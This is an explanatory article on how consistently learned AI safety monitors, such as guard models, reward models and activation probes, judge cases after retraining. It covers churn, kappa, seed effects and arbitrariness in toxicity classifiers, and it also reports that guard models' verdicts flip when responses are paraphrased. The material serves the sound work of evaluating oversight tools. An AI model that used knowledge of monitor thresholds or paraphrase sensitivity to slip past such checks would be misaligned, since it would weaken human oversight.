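# Whether a retrained AI safety monitor gives the same verdicts: reproducibility across training runs

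## What a learned monitor is, and what changes when it is retrained

A learned safety monitor, also called a guard model or safety classifier, is a trained model that people use to judge whether a piece of text, an action or another model's internal state is unsafe. AI companies run monitors alongside chatbots and agents to screen a request before the chatbot answers it, stop an answer partway through, or send a conversation to a human reviewer.

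A learned monitor gets its rules from training rather than from a person writing them by hand. The developer chooses a recipe, which consists of the training data, the code, the architecture, the pretrained model to start from, and settings such as the size of each update. Carrying out the recipe once is called a training run, and it produces one set of weights, the numbers that determine what the model computes. Most training runs involve chance, so a second run of the same recipe usually produces different weights. The two monitors can be equally accurate on a benchmark and still disagree about individual cases. For example, one might flag a nurse's question about overdose thresholds while the other lets it pass. What a developer learned about particular cases by testing the first monitor therefore applies to the second only where the two agree.

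### Three kinds of monitor

A fine-tuned text classifier is a language model that a developer has trained further to label text. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) adds a linear layer to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight language model. At each token (a word or piece of a word) of a chatbot's answer, the layer computes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, which gives a probability that the answer so far is unsafe. The streaming guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has two added classification layers, one for the user's prompt and one for the answer. Other classifiers write their verdict as text. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard 3 generates a judgement of safe or unsafe and names the category of harm.

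A reward model scores a response to a prompt. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a chatbot towards answers that score highly. Given a request for help with a burglary, a reward model might score a refusal at 2.1 and a set of instructions at −0.4. The training data typically consist of pairs of answers, *a* and *b*, where a person has marked *a* as better. Training lowers the quantity −log σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A reward model becomes a monitor when someone uses low scores as a reason to block answers. What counts as a low score can change with retraining, because the formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 3 to every score would leave it unchanged, so two training runs can produce scales with different zero points.

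A probe is a small classifier that a developer trains on a larger model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. For each token of a request, they took a vector of activations from a middle layer of Gemini. Their simplest probe multiplies each vector by a learned weight vector and averages the results over the request. More elaborate probes first pass the vectors through a small neural network, or weight some tokens more heavily than others. Gemini computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

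### From score to verdict

A score is not yet a decision. Kramár and colleagues write the step from one to the other as a comparison with a threshold τ:

verdict(x) = 1 if σ(f(x) + b) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

In this formula, f(x) is the probe's raw score for case x, b is a learned constant, and a verdict of 1 means unsafe. They chose the threshold τ with the lowest weighted error on validation data, which are cases kept apart from the training set. False alarms on ordinary traffic carried a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. The threshold therefore depends on the scores from a particular training run. A second run gets its own threshold unless the developer keeps the old one.

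HaloGuard 2.0 marks an answer as unsafe if a single token reaches a probability of 0.975, or if two tokens in a row reach 0.70. Suppose the most suspicious pair of neighbouring tokens in an answer scores 0.71 and 0.72 after one training run, and 0.69 and 0.70 after another. Only the first monitor would stop the answer, although each score differs by just 0.02. A much larger shift, from 0.75 to 0.95 on both tokens, would not change the verdict. How often two runs disagree therefore depends on how many answers score close to the threshold as well as on how far the scores shift.

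Companies that use another company's monitor face the same problem, even though they don't train it themselves. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, along with a yes-or-no flag. Its documentation warns that customers' policies that rely on the scores may need recalibration, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model. An upgrade usually involves more than retraining with the same method, but in both cases a customer with a fixed threshold is applying it to new scores.

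### Where chance enters a training run

Take a developer who is fine-tuning a text classifier. The run begins from the base model, the pretrained model underneath, whose weights are the same every time. Any new weights need starting values, and the usual practice is to draw them from a random-number generator. (A developer can also start a new linear layer at zero, which removes this source of chance.)

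Next the program shuffles the training examples and splits them into small batches. For each batch, it computes the model's scores, compares them with the labels, and adjusts every trainable weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Each update starts from the weights left by the previous one, so an example's effect depends on when it appears, and a different shuffle leads to different final weights. Many training recipes also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of the model's units at each step so that the model can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

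The remaining source of variation is rounding in computer arithmetic, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, representable numbers near 100,000,000 lie 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. A graphics processor (GPU) computes long sums in pieces, and the way it splits them can depend on the batch size.

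In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how such rounding affects probes that are already trained. He ran the same probes on activations from three language models while varying the batch size and the numerical precision. When the probes read the end of the prompt, 0.076% of their verdicts changed. At 32-bit precision, with only the batch size varied, no verdict changed in 201,960 evaluations. The effect was larger for probes that read text the model was generating, because a rounding difference occasionally led the model to choose a different word, after which the two runs continued with different text. By the twentieth generated token, 12.9% of verdicts changed in the cases where the texts had diverged. These probes classified film reviews by sentiment and text messages as spam, and Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, since they work on harder cases with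 narrower margins. We can also infer little from his figures about rounding during training, where each small difference feeds into the next update and can grow over thousands of steps.

Not every recipe contains all four sources. Kramár and colleagues used the whole training set for every update, so the order of examples did not affect their probes. They trained each probe 100 times from different starting values and kept the version with the lowest validation error. Khatri used batches of 256 examples and, in the neural-network probes, 10% dropout. Measuring how much each source contributes to disagreement requires experiments that vary one source at a time.

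### What a seed fixes and what it leaves open

A computer's random-number generator is a deterministic program that starts from a number, called the seed, and produces the same sequence whenever the seed is the same. Setting the seed can therefore fix the starting weights, the shuffles and the dropout choices.

Fixing the seed does not remove all variation between runs. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page for one of the main software libraries for training neural networks, does not guarantee identical results across versions of the library or across platforms, and warns that a CPU and a GPU may give different results from the same seed. Python and the numerical library NumPy have their own random-number generators, which need separate seeds, as do the helper processes that load data. Some operations are not deterministic on a GPU. One component times several algorithms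 at the start of a job and keeps the fastest, so noise in the timing can change which algorithm the rest of the job uses. PyTorch has a setting that requires deterministic algorithms and halts with an error where none exists, but it often slows the job.

Training can be repeated exactly, at least for small models. Khatri fixed the seed, the software and the deterministic settings, then retrained all his probes from the same stored activations. All 7,776 evaluations gave the same accuracy and F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) as before.

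This is reassuring for debugging and audits, but the seed only determines which of many possible monitors the recipe produces, and nobody has a reason to think that seed 42 leads to better judgements than seed 43. Khatri notes that he did not train with a second seed, so his result shows that a run can be repeated, but not whether a run with another seed would give the same verdicts. Reusing a seed also helps little once the developer has to change something else. If the new base model has layers of a different size, the same seed fills them with different starting values.

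### Other reasons for a verdict to change

Safety judgements also vary for reasons unrelated to retraining, and some of the best-known figures on instability concern these.

Sampling can make a single frozen model answer the same question in several ways, because a chatbot usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four chat models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the choice of words is). Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then classified each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the answers to between 18 and 28% of prompts fell into more than one category.

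Part of that instability comes from the middle category. When Larsen merged partial compliance with full compliance, the average fell from 24.9% to 17.8%, and when he merged it with refusal, the average fell to 11.4%. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely word, 5 to 12% of prompts changed category, which Larsen attributes to GPU arithmetic. The study tested whether chat models refuse and did not test monitors. Its seeds controlled how words were sampled, and the weights of the four models never changed. A monitor that outputs a score in one pass does not have this sampling variation, but one that writes its verdict as text can have it if the operator samples that text at random.

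The evidence on rewording the input does come from monitors. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open guard models from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. The models' scores run the other way, with 1 meaning safe, and the threshold was 0.5. In the paper's opening example, a guard model gives "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, so the second refusal is classified as unsafe.

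In a larger test, they had a language model paraphrase each of a set of responses and counted how often at least one paraphrase scored on the other side of the threshold from the original. This happened for under 1% of the responses that the guard had originally scored as confidently safe (0.75 or above), whichever model was tested. For responses originally scored as confidently unsafe (0.25 or below), the figure ranged from 36 to 75%.

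Those last numbers are somewhat doubtful. The same small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked whether they kept the meaning, and on a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted counted as close in meaning by the cut-off that Pinneri and Louizos adopted. A stricter setting raised this to 92% but missed nearly all the genuine matches. One of their examples turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", and a guard that scores these differently is arguably responding to a real difference in meaning. The sensitivity is probably real, since scores also spread out on paraphrases that people had written and checked by hand, but its size is uncertain. The tests also kept the weights fixed, and a monitor that treats every paraphrase alike could still disagree with a retrained copy of itself.

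A developer may also change the data or the labels, and then verdicts ought to change. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 based its verdicts on the user's prompt and largely ignored the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested it on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, and it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. They trained it further on 106,043 new examples built around its mistakes, then averaged the weights of the old and new versions, which cut false alarms by 38% across six benchmarks. These deliberate changes explain why the final monitor disagrees with the first on many cases, but they can't explain disagreements between two runs of an unchanged recipe.

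With these other causes set aside, the question is which cases get different verdicts when a developer runs the same training recipe twice, and what share of all cases they make up. For a case x, the monitor from the first run gives a score s₁(x), and its verdict v₁(x) is 1 if the score exceeds a threshold τ₁ and 0 otherwise. The second run gives v₂(x) in the same way from s₂(x) and τ₂. The share of cases where v₁(x) differs from v₂(x) is called the churn.

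## How to measure agreement between two training runs

For a test set of n cases, the formula for churn is

churn = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[v₁(xᵢ) ≠ v₂(xᵢ)].

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A developer can measure churn on ordinary traffic because nobody has to label the cases as harmful or harmless.

Churn is easy to misread when harm is rare, as it usually is in a monitor's traffic. Suppose a company tests two training runs on 10,000 transcripts, 100 of them harmful. Each run catches 80 of the harmful transcripts and raises 99 false alarms. The runs share 65 catches and 50 false alarms.

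| Transcripts | Both flag | Only run 1 flags | Only run 2 flags | Neither flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 65 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 50 | 49 | 49 | 9,752 | 9,900 |
| All | 115 | 64 | 64 | 9,757 | 10,000 |

Each run makes 119 mistakes (20 misses and 99 false alarms), so both are 98.81% accurate. They give opposite verdicts on 128 transcripts, a churn of 1.28%. The runs disagree on 30 of the 100 harmful transcripts, but churn is still low because neither run flags 9,752 of the harmless ones. These harmless transcripts also raise accuracy. A monitor that never flags anything would be 99% accurate here, and two such monitors would have no churn.

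A developer with labelled cases should therefore report churn separately for harmful and harmless ones, which in this example gives 30% and 0.99%. The direction of the flips matters too. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) separates right answers that become wrong from wrong answers that become right. It compares language models with compressed copies of themselves rather than with retrained ones, but the same arithmetic applies. Two models can both be 75% accurate even though 15% of the answers went from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right. For a monitor, it helps to count these flips separately for harmful and harmless cases, because a missed attack and a false alarm have different consequences. If the company replaces run 1 with run 2, the monitor will miss 15 attacks that run 1 caught and catch 15 that run 1 missed. It will also avoid 49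 of run 1's false alarms and raise 49 new ones.

### Overlap and kappa

One way to keep the easy harmless cases from dominating is to look only at what the monitors flag. If A and B are the sets of cases that the two runs flag, their intersection over union is

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

In the example, at least one run flags 243 transcripts and both runs flag 115 of those, so the flagged sets overlap by only 47%. The other 128 are the same flips that churn counts, but churn divides them by all 10,000 transcripts instead of 243. Adding another 10,000 harmless transcripts that neither run flags would halve the churn and leave the overlap unchanged.

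The overlap counts a shared false alarm the same as a shared catch. It also isn't corrected for chance. Two monitors that each flag a random half of all cases would overlap by about a third, and two that each flag a random 1.79% would overlap by about 1%.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 for comparing two human raters, does correct for chance:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp).

Here p_obs is the observed agreement, which equals 1 minus the churn. The expected agreement p_exp is how often two monitors with flag rates f₁ and f₂ would agree if their verdicts were independent. It equals f₁f₂ + (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂). In the example, both flag rates are 1.79%, so p_exp is 0.9648. The observed agreement is 0.9872, so kappa is about 0.64.

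Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa using a model in which the second monitor copies each of the first monitor's verdicts with some probability and otherwise flags at random at its usual rate. If the two monitors flag at the same rate, kappa equals the probability of copying. The two runs in the example agree as much as they would if run 2 had copied 64% of its verdicts from run 1 and chosen the rest at random.

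On the customary verbal scale for kappa, 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) calls the scale somewhat arbitrary and mentions a stricter reading, under which values below 0.60 indicate significant disagreement. Such labels mean little for a monitor. In the example, agreement is "substantial" even though the two runs disagree on 30% of the harmful transcripts.

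Kappa can also be computed on whether each verdict was right, instead of on the verdicts themselves. Klein and colleagues mostly use this version, called error consistency. When only two verdicts are possible, two monitors agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong, so the observed agreement is the same in both versions. The expected agreement differs because error consistency calculates it from the monitors' accuracies instead of their flag rates. For the same 10,000 transcripts, kappa is 0.64 on the verdicts and error consistency is about 0.46, so two papers could report these different values for the same pair of monitors.

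Another problem with kappa is that it cannot reach 1 when the two runs flag at different rates. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives an upper limit for error consistency of (1 − d)²/(1 + d²), where d is the gap between the two accuracies. The same limit applies to kappa on verdicts if d is the gap between flag rates. A gap of one percentage point gives a limit of 0.98, but kappa can only reach that limit if the monitors flag about half of all cases. Suppose one monitor flags 1% of transcripts, and the other flags the same 1% plus a further 1%. Their kappa is only 0.66 and their flagged sets overlap by 50%, even though the monitors may differ only in that one has a slightly lower threshold. If one monitor flags nothing, kappa is 0 however many transcripts the other flags. Anyone who reports kappa should therefore also report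 both flag rates.

These figures are also estimates from a limited number of cases. Klein and colleagues recommend measuring the uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws n cases at random from the test set, allowing duplicates, and recomputes kappa each time. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. In their simulations with 400 cases, the interval for kappa was about 0.2 wide, and wider still for classifiers that were nearly always right. Rare harms increase the uncertainty because even a large test set may contain few harmful cases. If the verdict flips on 30 of 100 harmful transcripts, the true flip rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 39%.

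### The limits that accuracy puts on churn

Developers nearly always know the accuracy of their monitors, and it restricts how much two of them can disagree. Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates, and let b be the share of cases that both monitors get wrong. The monitors disagree exactly where one of them is wrong and the other is right, so

churn = (e₁ − b) + (e₂ − b) = e₁ + e₂ − 2b.

The shared mistakes b can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates, and they can't fall below zero. Putting in these two extremes gives

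|e₁ − e₂| ≤ churn ≤ e₁ + e₂.

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) derives the same limits in terms of agreement. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) proves that the upper limit also holds for classifiers with more than two labels.

The lowest and highest churn that two models' accuracies allow are often far apart. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with 90% accuracy and a replacement with 91%. At best, the replacement keeps every correct answer and corrects mistakes on 1% of cases, so churn is 1%. At worst, it corrects all the old mistakes, which make up 10% of cases, but makes new ones on another 9%, so churn is 19%. The improvement in accuracy alone doesn't show which of these happened.

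For the two monitors in the example, churn must lie between 0 and 2.38%, so the observed 1.28% is more than half the maximum. The formula also gives the share of mistakes that the two runs have in common, which is 55 of each run's 119, or 46%. This share is often more useful than the churn itself, because a developer who studies one run's failures learns about fewer than half of the other's.

### More than two training runs

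One pair of runs may not be typical. Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, trained a small network many times to tell photographs of vehicles from photographs of animals. Churn between pairs of runs with different starting weights and batch orders ranged from 4.1% to 14.8% of the 8,000 test images. A few badly trained runs account for part of that spread, but someone who trained only two networks would not have known where in that range their pair fell.

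With a set of M runs, a developer can measure pairwise disagreement. For one case x it is the share of pairs that give opposite verdicts, which Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, write as

PD(x) = 1/(M(M − 1)) · Σ 1[vᵢ(x) ≠ vⱼ(x)],

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different runs. Averaging PD(x) over the test cases gives the same number as averaging the churn over all the pairs.

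The probability that two independent runs disagree on a case x depends only on the vote share p(x), the fraction of all possible training runs that would flag the case. The first run flags it and the second does not with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely, so the runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is zero when all runs give the same verdict and reaches its maximum of 50% when they are evenly split.

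Arbitrariness is the share of cases on which at least two of the M runs give different verdicts. (Watson-Daniels and colleagues call it empirical ambiguity.) A case escapes being counted only if all M runs flag it, with probability pᴹ, or none of them does, with probability (1 − p)ᴹ. The chance that a case counts as arbitrary is therefore

1 − pᴹ − (1 − p)ᴹ.

With two runs this equals 2p(1 − p), so the two measures coincide, but they diverge quickly as runs are added. For a case that 95% of training runs would flag, the expected pairwise disagreement is 9.5% however many runs the developer trains. The probability that the case counts as arbitrary is 9.5% with two runs, 40% with ten and 83% with 35. This probability rises even though the monitors are no less stable, because each extra run adds another chance of a different verdict.

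Arbitrariness figures from different experiments are therefore hard to compare. In a study of toxic-text classifiers, Gomez and colleagues kept 35 runs of one recipe and 16 of another. A case with a vote share of 95% would have an 83% chance of being counted as arbitrary in the first set and a 56% chance in the second. A fair comparison would recompute arbitrariness for the first recipe using 16 of its 35 runs, drawn at random, or would use pairwise disagreement for both.

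The choice of runs matters as well as their number. Gomez and colleagues trained 40 and 20 classifiers and discarded those that were clearly less accurate than a public reference model. This is sensible because nobody would deploy a run that had obviously failed, but a stricter filter would probably have left classifiers that were more similar to each other.

Pairwise disagreement is an average, so it doesn't show how disagreement is distributed across cases. A value of 10% could mean that the runs are evenly split on a fifth of the cases and unanimous on the rest, or that every case has a vote share of about 95%. With ten runs, arbitrariness would be about 20% in the first situation and 42% in the second. A developer might send the evenly split fifth to human reviewers, but the second situation has no such group. Plotting how many cases have each vote share would distinguish the two.

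Vote shares from a few runs are only rough estimates, however. If 95% of all possible runs would flag a case, ten runs will all flag it about 60% of the time, so a unanimous vote of ten does not prove that the next run will agree. Having many pairs to compare does not make up for having few runs. Ten runs form 45 pairs, but each run appears in nine of them, so one unusual run can affect all nine.

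### When disagreement equals error

If two monitors have the same error rate e, the limits above allow any churn from 0 to 2e. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* that churn between image classifiers tends to be close to e. If this held for monitors, a developer could estimate the error rate on new traffic without labelling any of it, by training a second run and counting the verdicts that differ.

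Jiang and colleagues proved that the equality holds on average over training runs if the vote shares are calibrated. A monitor's vote shares are calibrated if, among all the cases flagged by a fraction q of training runs, a fraction q are harmful. For example, if 80% of training runs flag each of 1,000 transcripts, then 800 of those transcripts should be harmful.

The proof for two verdicts is short. Take all the cases with vote share q. As shown above, two runs disagree on each of them with probability 2q(1 − q). For the error rate, calibration tells us that a fraction q of the cases are harmful, and a run misses each of these with probability 1 − q. The other 1 − q are harmless, and a run wrongly flags each of them with probability q. The expected error rate is

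q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q),

which is the same as the expected disagreement. This is true at every value of q, so it is also true of the average over all cases. In effect, the correct label behaves like the vote of one more training run, and a run disagrees with the truth as often as it disagrees with another run.

The equality between disagreement and error applies to groups of cases and can be badly wrong for a single case. If every run misses a harmful transcript, the runs agree completely even though they are all wrong. Calibration requires that harmful transcripts make up a negligible share of those that no run flags.

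To see what happens without calibration, let r be the fraction of cases with vote share q that are actually harmful. The error rate is then r(1 − q) + (1 − r)q, and subtracting the disagreement leaves

error − disagreement = (r − q)(1 − 2q).

The error rate exceeds the disagreement rate whenever the runs' votes are more lopsided than the true labels justify. For example, if only 10% of training runs recognise a new style of attack, a monitor misses 90% of those attacks on average, but two monitors from different runs disagree on only 18% of them. A developer who used disagreement to estimate error would underestimate it by a factor of five.

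Jiang and colleagues tested the equality on networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. For networks trained on the same 10,000 images from different starting weights, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement was 30.7%. With different data orders instead, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%. They also proved that the gap between error and disagreement can't exceed a measure of calibration error that adds up the differences between vote shares and actual frequencies over all classes. This limit was loose in both experiments, at about 0.10, roughly three times the actual gap.

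The equality between disagreement rate and test error is less dependable when the test data differ from the training data. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture and tested them on others. For pretrained networks, the equality held approximately for most combinations of styles but failed for three, including networks trained on photographs and tested on sketches. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) examined 25 networks trained on the same photographs. Calibration was worse on images where the networks disagreed more, and worse overall on a second collection of images from other sources.

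Kirsch and Gal also object that the argument is circular. Checking whether the vote shares are calibrated on new data requires labels for that data, and with those labels one could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this. However, Kirsch and Gal also found that error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, even where calibration was poor. Disagreement may therefore be a decent warning sign in practice, although the theorem doesn't explain why.

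Safety monitors give a further reason for doubt, which neither paper tested. Developers often set the threshold high to avoid false alarms. Google DeepMind, for example, gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. A transcript with an even chance of being harmful may then get a vote share near zero, so the choice of threshold itself breaks calibration.

The other reason is that harmless cases can produce the equality on their own. In the 10,000-transcript example, the churn of 1.28% is close to the error rate of 1.19%, so the rule appears to work, but only because both figures are about 1% among the 9,900 harmless transcripts. Among the harmful transcripts, the churn is 30% and the error rate is 20%.

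### Comparing scores instead of verdicts

All the measures so far depend on a threshold. A developer who has not chosen one yet, or who expects to change it, may want to know whether two runs rank cases in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation sorts the n cases by score in each run and compares their positions. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of case i, and there are no ties, then

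ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

It is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Adding a constant to every score makes no difference to it, which suits reward models, whose zero point can move between training runs. (Random noise in the individual scores lowers the correlation, and needs a correction of its own.)

Rank correlation gives every case the same weight, including the thousands nowhere near the threshold. Suppose two runs put the same 1,000 of 10,000 transcripts at the top but order them in unrelated ways, while ranking the remaining 9,000 identically. The rank correlation is 0.999, but if each run flags its top 179, the flagged sets overlap by only about 10%. Conversely, two runs that rank the top 200 identically and order the rest at random relative to each other have a correlation of about 0.06 but no flips at the same cut-off. For a monitor,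 it makes more sense to compute the correlation among high-scoring cases only and report it with the overlap.

Another option is to measure how far the scores move. Churn counts a flip from 0.51 to 0.49 the same as a flip from 0.95 to 0.05. Bhojanapalli and colleagues propose a "surrogate churn" that gives the larger flip more weight. For each case, it divides each model's class probabilities by that model's highest, raises these ratios to a power α, and takes half the total absolute difference between the two models. With α = 1 and two classes, the small flip counts as about 0.04 and the large one as about 0.95. As α grows, the measure approaches ordinary churn.

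On a standard image classification task, one study found a surrogate churn of 9.2% and an ordinary churn of 8.0%, and concluded that the disagreement between runs was not just an effect of near-ties. This is suggestive, but surrogate churn also counts score changes that don't change the verdict, so the average doesn't show how far the scores moved on the images whose verdicts flipped. The measure also assumes that the verdict is the most probable class, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.975 would need a version built around that threshold.

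Banerjee and colleagues take a different approach and compare the whole distribution of scores. For a run k, let Gₖ(t) be the share of test cases that score t or less. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between two such curves:

D = maxₜ |G₁(t) − G₂(t)|.

A monitor with threshold t flags a share 1 − G(t) of cases, so D is the largest difference between the two runs' flag rates at any common threshold.

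One procedure is to train many runs, average their curves into a reference, and test whether a new run's curve is compatible with it. Splitting the test set gives the reference and the new run N cases each. With a 1% risk of a false rejection, the test rejects the new run if the gap between the two curves exceeds √(ln(200)/N), which is 3.6 percentage points for 4,000 cases and 0.23 points for a million.

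Neither figure is quite what a developer needs. The test rejects nearly every run when samples are very large, because it detects even trivial differences, but with 4,000 cases a monitor could double its flag rate from 1.79% to 3.58% without failing.

To make the test less sensitive on large samples, Banerjee and colleagues allow it to discount some of the new run's cases. They reweight the cases, giving none more than 1/(1 − α) times its original weight, and find the smallest α at which the run passes. An α of 0.05 means roughly that the run looks typical once 5% of its cases are set aside. Among nine vehicle-and-animal classifiers with accuracies between 91.1% and 91.8%, seven needed an α below 0.03. The other two needed 0.13 and 0.20 and also disagreed most with the rest of the runs, so the test identified atypical runs that accuracy alone would not have revealed. Limiting the comparison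 to pairs in which both runs had an α of at most 0.05 reduced the highest churn from 14.8% to 7.4%.

That link between typical scores and low churn was observed in these classifiers and does not follow from the test. The curves show how many cases received each score, but not which cases. If run 2 swapped the scores that run 1 gave transcripts A and B, the curves would be identical even if both verdicts flipped. Conversely, a run whose scores are all 0.1 higher could fail the test but flip no verdicts if the developer raises the threshold by 0.1. The test is a good way to check whether an old threshold will still flag about as many cases after retraining, but checking whether it flags the same ones requires comparing the verdicts case by case.

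## Toxicity classifiers that are equally accurate but disagree

Gomez and colleagues made this kind of case-by-case comparison in 2024 for toxicity classifiers, which online platforms use to find abusive posts. They changed only the random seed between training runs. On about a third of the test sentences, the 35 classifiers they kept from one training recipe did not all give the same verdict. Researchers use three easily confused terms for this problem.

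### Rashomon sets, predictive multiplicity and underspecification

A Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform about equally well on the same task. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, trace its use in machine learning to a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman. Gomez and colleagues define the set as

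R(ε) = {h : Err(h) ≤ (1 + ε) · Err(h_ref)}.

Here h_ref is a reference model, Err is the share of training examples that a model gets wrong, and ε is the tolerance. If the reference model is wrong on 10% of examples and ε is 0.1, the set contains every model of the chosen architecture that is wrong on at most 11%. Nobody can list every such model for a neural network with millions of weights, so researchers usually retrain the model many times and keep the versions whose error is within the limit.

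Two equally accurate monitors can miss very different numbers of attacks, so Ganesh and colleagues allow models to be compared on several performance measures, each with its own tolerance. A developer could require monitors to have similar rates of missed attacks and similar rates of false alarms. Each added requirement can only shrink the set of monitors that count as performing equally well.

Predictive multiplicity means that members of a Rashomon set give conflicting verdicts on individual cases. Models with different weights can still agree on every case. For example, reordering a network's hidden units along with their connecting weights changes the weights but not the scores. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), however, a linear classifier with an error within 1% of the baseline's contradicted the baseline on 17% of individuals. The 17% is a worst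 case, because it comes from a search for the competing model that conflicts most with the baseline. A developer who retrains may never get that model.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training recipe underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They worry that these models may behave differently on other data.

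In one experiment, they fine-tuned BERT, an early Google language model, 100 times on the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On one of the standard tests, accuracy ranged only from 83.4 to 84.4%. They then used harder tests in which common shortcuts fail. For example, sentences that share many words usually imply each other in the training data, and one test uses pairs chosen to break that pattern. Accuracy varied much more on most of the harder tests. The rank correlation between accuracy on the standard test and on the shared-words test was only 0.07, so a developer could not have used the standard test to find the runs that avoided the shortcut.

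D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with failures that the training data cause in every run. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predict cancer in the training images, so any accurate run would learn to use them. This distinction can help diagnose a monitor's failures. If five training runs all miss the same attack, the cause is probably in the data or the labels. If two catch it and three miss it, the data were probably compatible with either result, and chance determined which one each run produced.

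### Forty runs of one recipe and twenty of another

Gomez and colleagues began with the eight most downloaded English-language toxicity classifiers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The most accurate was a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, with about 355 million parameters. Its developers had fine-tuned it on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about social groups. Gomez and colleagues used this model as their reference, repeated its fine-tuning 40 times on 4,601 examples, and kept 35 of the runs. The random seed determined the starting weights of the classification layer and the order of the examples.

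They did the same 20 times with a smaller RoBERTa model (about 124 million parameters) and 100,000 online comments from the Jigsaw collection, and kept 16 of the runs. The table gives the results on four sets of test sentences.

| Test sentences | ToxiGen-trained: pairwise disagreement | ToxiGen-trained: arbitrariness | Jigsaw-trained: pairwise disagreement | Jigsaw-trained: arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
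| ToxiGen | 6.8% | 28.6% | 4.3% | 15.4% |
| DynaHate | 8.4% | 34.1% | 6.0% | 21.8% |
| Social Bias Frames | 8.7% | 34.4% | 7.2% | 24.4% |
| HateExplain | 8.4% | 31.9% | 8.5% | 26.6% |
| Total | 8.3% | 34.2% | 6.9% | 23.9% |

Part of the gap in arbitrariness between the two recipes comes from the different numbers of runs. On pairwise disagreement, the recipes are closer.

The accuracy filter made little difference. Including all 40 ToxiGen-trained runs raises arbitrariness on DynaHate from 34.1 to 35.1%. The filter is also weaker than "equally accurate" suggests, because it compares errors on the training data, where the retrained classifiers averaged 98.2% accuracy. On ToxiGen test sentences, their accuracy averaged 85.0% and ranged from 83.4 to 86.8%. Nobody checked whether they were equally accurate on the other three collections, which supply most of the test sentences.

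The public reference model is 83.4% accurate on ToxiGen but only 58.1% on DynaHate, where people wrote sentences specifically to fool a classifier. Two retrained classifiers disagree on only 8.4% of DynaHate, but if they are about as accurate as the reference model, each gets roughly 42% of it wrong. A developer who used disagreement to estimate error, as Jiang and colleagues proposed for image classifiers, would then underestimate it by a factor of five. Even on ToxiGen, the average error is 15.0%, more than twice the disagreement of 6.8%, so two runs make the same mistake on about 11.6% of sentences, or roughly three quarters of each run's errors.

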